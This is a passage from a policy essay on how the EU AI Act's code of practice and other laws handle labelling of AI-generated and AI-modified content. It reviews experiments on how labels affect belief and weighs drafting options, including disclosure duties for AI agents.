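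The two definitions also stay separate only as long as platforms don't reveal the hidden marks to viewers. The code encourages providers to make their detectors available within platforms. If a platform then shows viewers what the detector found, a poster from which AI removed a bystander could carry a public notice that no deployer had to add. Meta had this problem when it based its labels partly on other companies' metadata. California will require large platforms to show provenance data from 2027, so the problem will soon be common there.

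One remedy would be to word the two notices differently. A platform displaying a mark could write "an AI tool processed this file", and a deployer could write "this scene did not happen" or "AI-generated voice". The objection is that few people compare the wording of small notices. But the duties have different purposes, and a law that defines them separately should not let both appear on a screen as just "AI".

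### The code and its drafts

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content adequate for showing compliance. About 190 organizations had signed it by 31 July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) required deployers to sort the content they label into two classes. "Fully AI-generated" content had no authentic human material in it. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work in a way that affected, for example, its meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone. Examples of assistance included removing objects, rewriting text, applying beauty filters that change someone's apparent age, and making seemingly small edits, such as removing noise so that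 an interviewee appears to be somewhere else.

| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of content | Two, compulsory | None | None compulsory; "generated" or "modified" encouraged |
| Main element of the label | A two-letter acronym, which could be "KI" or "IA" | "AI", in English | "AI", unless national language law prevents it |
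| EU icon | Planned | Samples for discussion | Three versions, free and optional |
| Short video | A disclaimer at the start, or an icon throughout | An icon throughout | A label at the start and, where possible, at intervals |

*Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) dropped the two classes. The European Commission presented the new draft as more flexible and less burdensome, and the drafters said they had made anything beyond the Act's obligations voluntary. The Act supports that explanation, since it requires deployers to disclose that content "has been artificially generated or manipulated" but not to specify which.

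Before the second draft appeared, WITNESS had objected that viewers would struggle to interpret the classes and that deployers could not apply them consistently. The law firm Cooley (2026), in its summary of the second draft, calls the deleted requirement a significant ongoing classification burden. The classes mainly sorted content that already needed a label, and the first draft had already left the key definitions to the Commission's guidelines, so AI Central goes too far when it suspects that the drafters tried to define the most important boundary in the system, failed, and removed it. But deleting the list of examples did leave deployers with less guidance until July.

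None of these critics gives a better reason for dropping the classes, which is that the share of AI material in a fake is a poor guide to how deceitful it is. The first draft described the classes as showing "different degrees of deceitful content". Yet a face swap that puts a politician into genuine footage of a bribe would have been classed only as "AI-assisted", while a generated picture of an imaginary nurse in a hospital brochure would have had the worse-sounding label "fully AI-generated".

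The EU keeps the distinction as an option, with separate icons for generated and modified content. PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* reports that the icon for fully generated content is for work with no human-created elements or editorial control "apart from prompting". That exception suits a one-line request for a picture, but it works less well with current models, which can take in whole files. If a reporter pastes 2,000 words of interview notes into a prompt and asks for an article, the notes are both a human-created element and part of the prompt, so it is unclear whether the icon applies.

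The annex to the final code describes user tests in several member states. People noticed all the designs, but those with clear text such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. The annex gives no sample size or effect size. It is slightly odd that the drafters left the text optional after finding it so useful, though the Act's wording probably gave them little choice. The tests measured whether people noticed and understood the icon, which is easier to achieve than changing what they believe.

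The code's rules on detection results are more careful. Google asked for a simple "Detected / Not Detected" result, but the final text requires providers, where technically feasible, to indicate whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. This detail is useful because signed metadata is much stronger evidence than a statistical pattern in 200 words of prose. The code also lets providers restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts while the technique remains unreliable.

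### What experiments on labels have found

Experiments have tested several of the assumptions behind the triggers, including the assumption that a neutral notice costs honest makers little.

Readers distinguish words about origin from words about deception. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, Epstein, Fang, Arechar and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which labels fitted various kinds of content. People applied "AI generated" and "generated with an AI tool" to AI content whether or not it was misleading. They associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI had made it. The EU's Act uses "manipulated" for anything AI has altered, so a label with that word could suggest deception where there is none. The code's "modified" is better for a label meant to be neutral.

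A neutrally worded label can still change how people judge content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, even when it was true or a human had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

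The EU requires deployers to label an article only if nobody has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it, so readers who assume that a labeled article came from an unsupervised machine will often be right. They would be wrong about an article that a journalist wrote and a model translated, which is another reason to be careful about showing watermark results to the public.

In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker, Raphael and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, showing them true and false claims illustrated with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels on the AI images made false claims less credible, as legislators would hope, but they also made true claims less credible. When some images carried labels, people found false claims with unlabelled human-made images more credible.

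The finding about unlabelled images resembles an older one about fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear, Collins and colleagues put warnings on only some false headlines. Among 5,271 participants, those who saw these warnings judged the unmarked false headlines more accurate than a group that saw no warnings did. In a second study of 1,568 people, the effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified.

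Whether labels reduce overall belief in fakes therefore depends on the share of fakes that are labelled. Suppose a label lowers belief in a labelled fake by r points and raises belief in every unlabelled fake by g points. Average belief in fakes falls only if the labelled share is greater than g / (r + g). For example, with invented values of 10 for r and 2 for g, the labelled share must be greater than about 17 percent. If only 5 percent of fakes are labelled, average belief rises by 1.4 points. This condition matters because people who intend to deceive seldom label their work, and the EU doesn't require private individuals to do so.

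Labels can also have no effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Telling people that an AI model had written the arguments made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. A likely reason for the contrast with headlines is that readers can weigh an argument without trusting its author, but must take a headline's facts on trust.

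A deepfake may still influence viewers who believe a warning that it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The videos continued to influence judgements of guilt among people who had accepted the warning that they were fake. Voters who believe a label marking a candidate's confession as fake may therefore still think worse of the candidate.

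On this evidence, a neutral notice on a headline or picture does some harm, though the harm seems modest. The case for labelling every use of AI therefore has to rest on people's interest in knowing. That case is stronger for the condolence letter than for the landscape with the missing power line.

### Four drafting options

Legislators can keep the list of exempt edits outside the statute. The AI Act's text on standard editing didn't change between May and July 2026, yet translations went from needing a mark to being exempt. California put its list of minor modifications in the statute, so it would need a new bill to make the same change. A list outside the statute is faster to update, which helps when editing tools change every few months. But an official can then change what the law requires without a vote, and a court may disagree with the list. A transition rule would help with the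 first problem. A provider that relied on a published example could stay protected for, say, six months after the example changed. The rule would do less to protect providers if a court disagreed with the list, unless the statute gave the list legal force.

Graded labels answer the complaint that a single label covers both removing a speck of dust and fabricating a riot. The experiments lend them some support, since readers who see "AI-generated" seem to imagine more automation than there was. But the first draft graded content by how much AI was used, which is the wrong scale, and grading by deceptiveness would require the judgement that made California's law so hard to apply. A label that describes what the AI did avoids both problems. The final code encourages deployers to disclose what the AI system modified, and a label such as "Face altered with AI" needs no threshold between assistance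 and generation. But an accurate description can be uninformative. "Object removed" would describe both removing the litter bin from the quay and removing the padlock from the fire exit.

A category for content of unknown origin would address people's false confidence in unlabelled files. China's graded notices already do this in part, although Chinese platforms attach nothing to a file in which they find no sign of AI. The second fact-checking experiment suggests that explicit categories help, because unmarked headlines lost their extra credibility once people could see which ones had been verified.

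If 50 of 1,000 posts carry an AI mark and 100 carry a camera's provenance data, the other 850 would be labelled "unknown origin". People would soon stop noticing a label that appeared on 85 percent of posts. It would also lump together files that nobody checked, files whose marks were lost, and files that somebody ran through the wrong company's detector. Signatories to the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, which should reduce the last group. The label makes more sense where people have a particular reason to ask where something came from, such as beside a political advertisement or in the results of a provenance check, than on every holiday photograph.

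The remaining option is to regulate systems instead of judging whether each item is synthetic. A regulator would check whether an image generator marks its output reliably and how often its detector is wrong. Inspectors can do this at a reasonable cost. AI Central cites an audit of 50 generative AI systems, done before the EU duty began, that found invisible watermarks in only eight. Examining pictures one at a time could not have revealed as much. The code moves in this direction by requiring signatories to test their marking under realistic conditions, before release and regularly afterwards.

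Google objects that such testing and monitoring requirements have no basis in the Act, and wants them removed or made optional. A legislature could supply that basis, so this is a weak objection to the idea itself. A stronger objection is that a good system can still fail individuals. A provider that handles 10 million files a day and gets 0.5 percent of them wrong makes 50,000 mistakes a day, and may be fully compliant. System duties therefore need a complaints procedure beside them, so that a photographer whose genuine picture carries a false AI mark can have somebody look at it. The code requires deployers to review substantiated reports of wrong labels and correct them without undue delay, but a photographer with a complaint about a provider's hidden mark is in a weaker position.

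### Disclosure by agents

Requiring the system to disclose that it is AI works best for AI agents, whose output is often too short to watermark or leaves no file at all. The EU's guidelines cover the case of an agent emailing a hotel, where either a clerk or a program might read the message. If the provider can't reliably tell in advance whether an agent will deal with a person, it must design the agent to disclose that it is AI whenever that is possible. According to Faegre Drinker, the agent must also identify the person or organization it is acting for. A generic word such as "assistant" isn't enough. The agent must repeat the disclosure at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it seeks authorization.

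None of this requires anyone to decide whether the email is synthetic, substantially altered or deceptive. "I am an AI agent booking rooms for the ferry company" is also more useful to the clerk than a statement that software wrote the email, because the clerk then knows who will pay and whom to call if the booking is wrong.

Read literally, the disclosure rule reduces the privacy of the people the agent represents. Someone who phones a clinic to ask what a test costs doesn't have to give a name, but if the same person sends an agent to ask, the agent has to give one.
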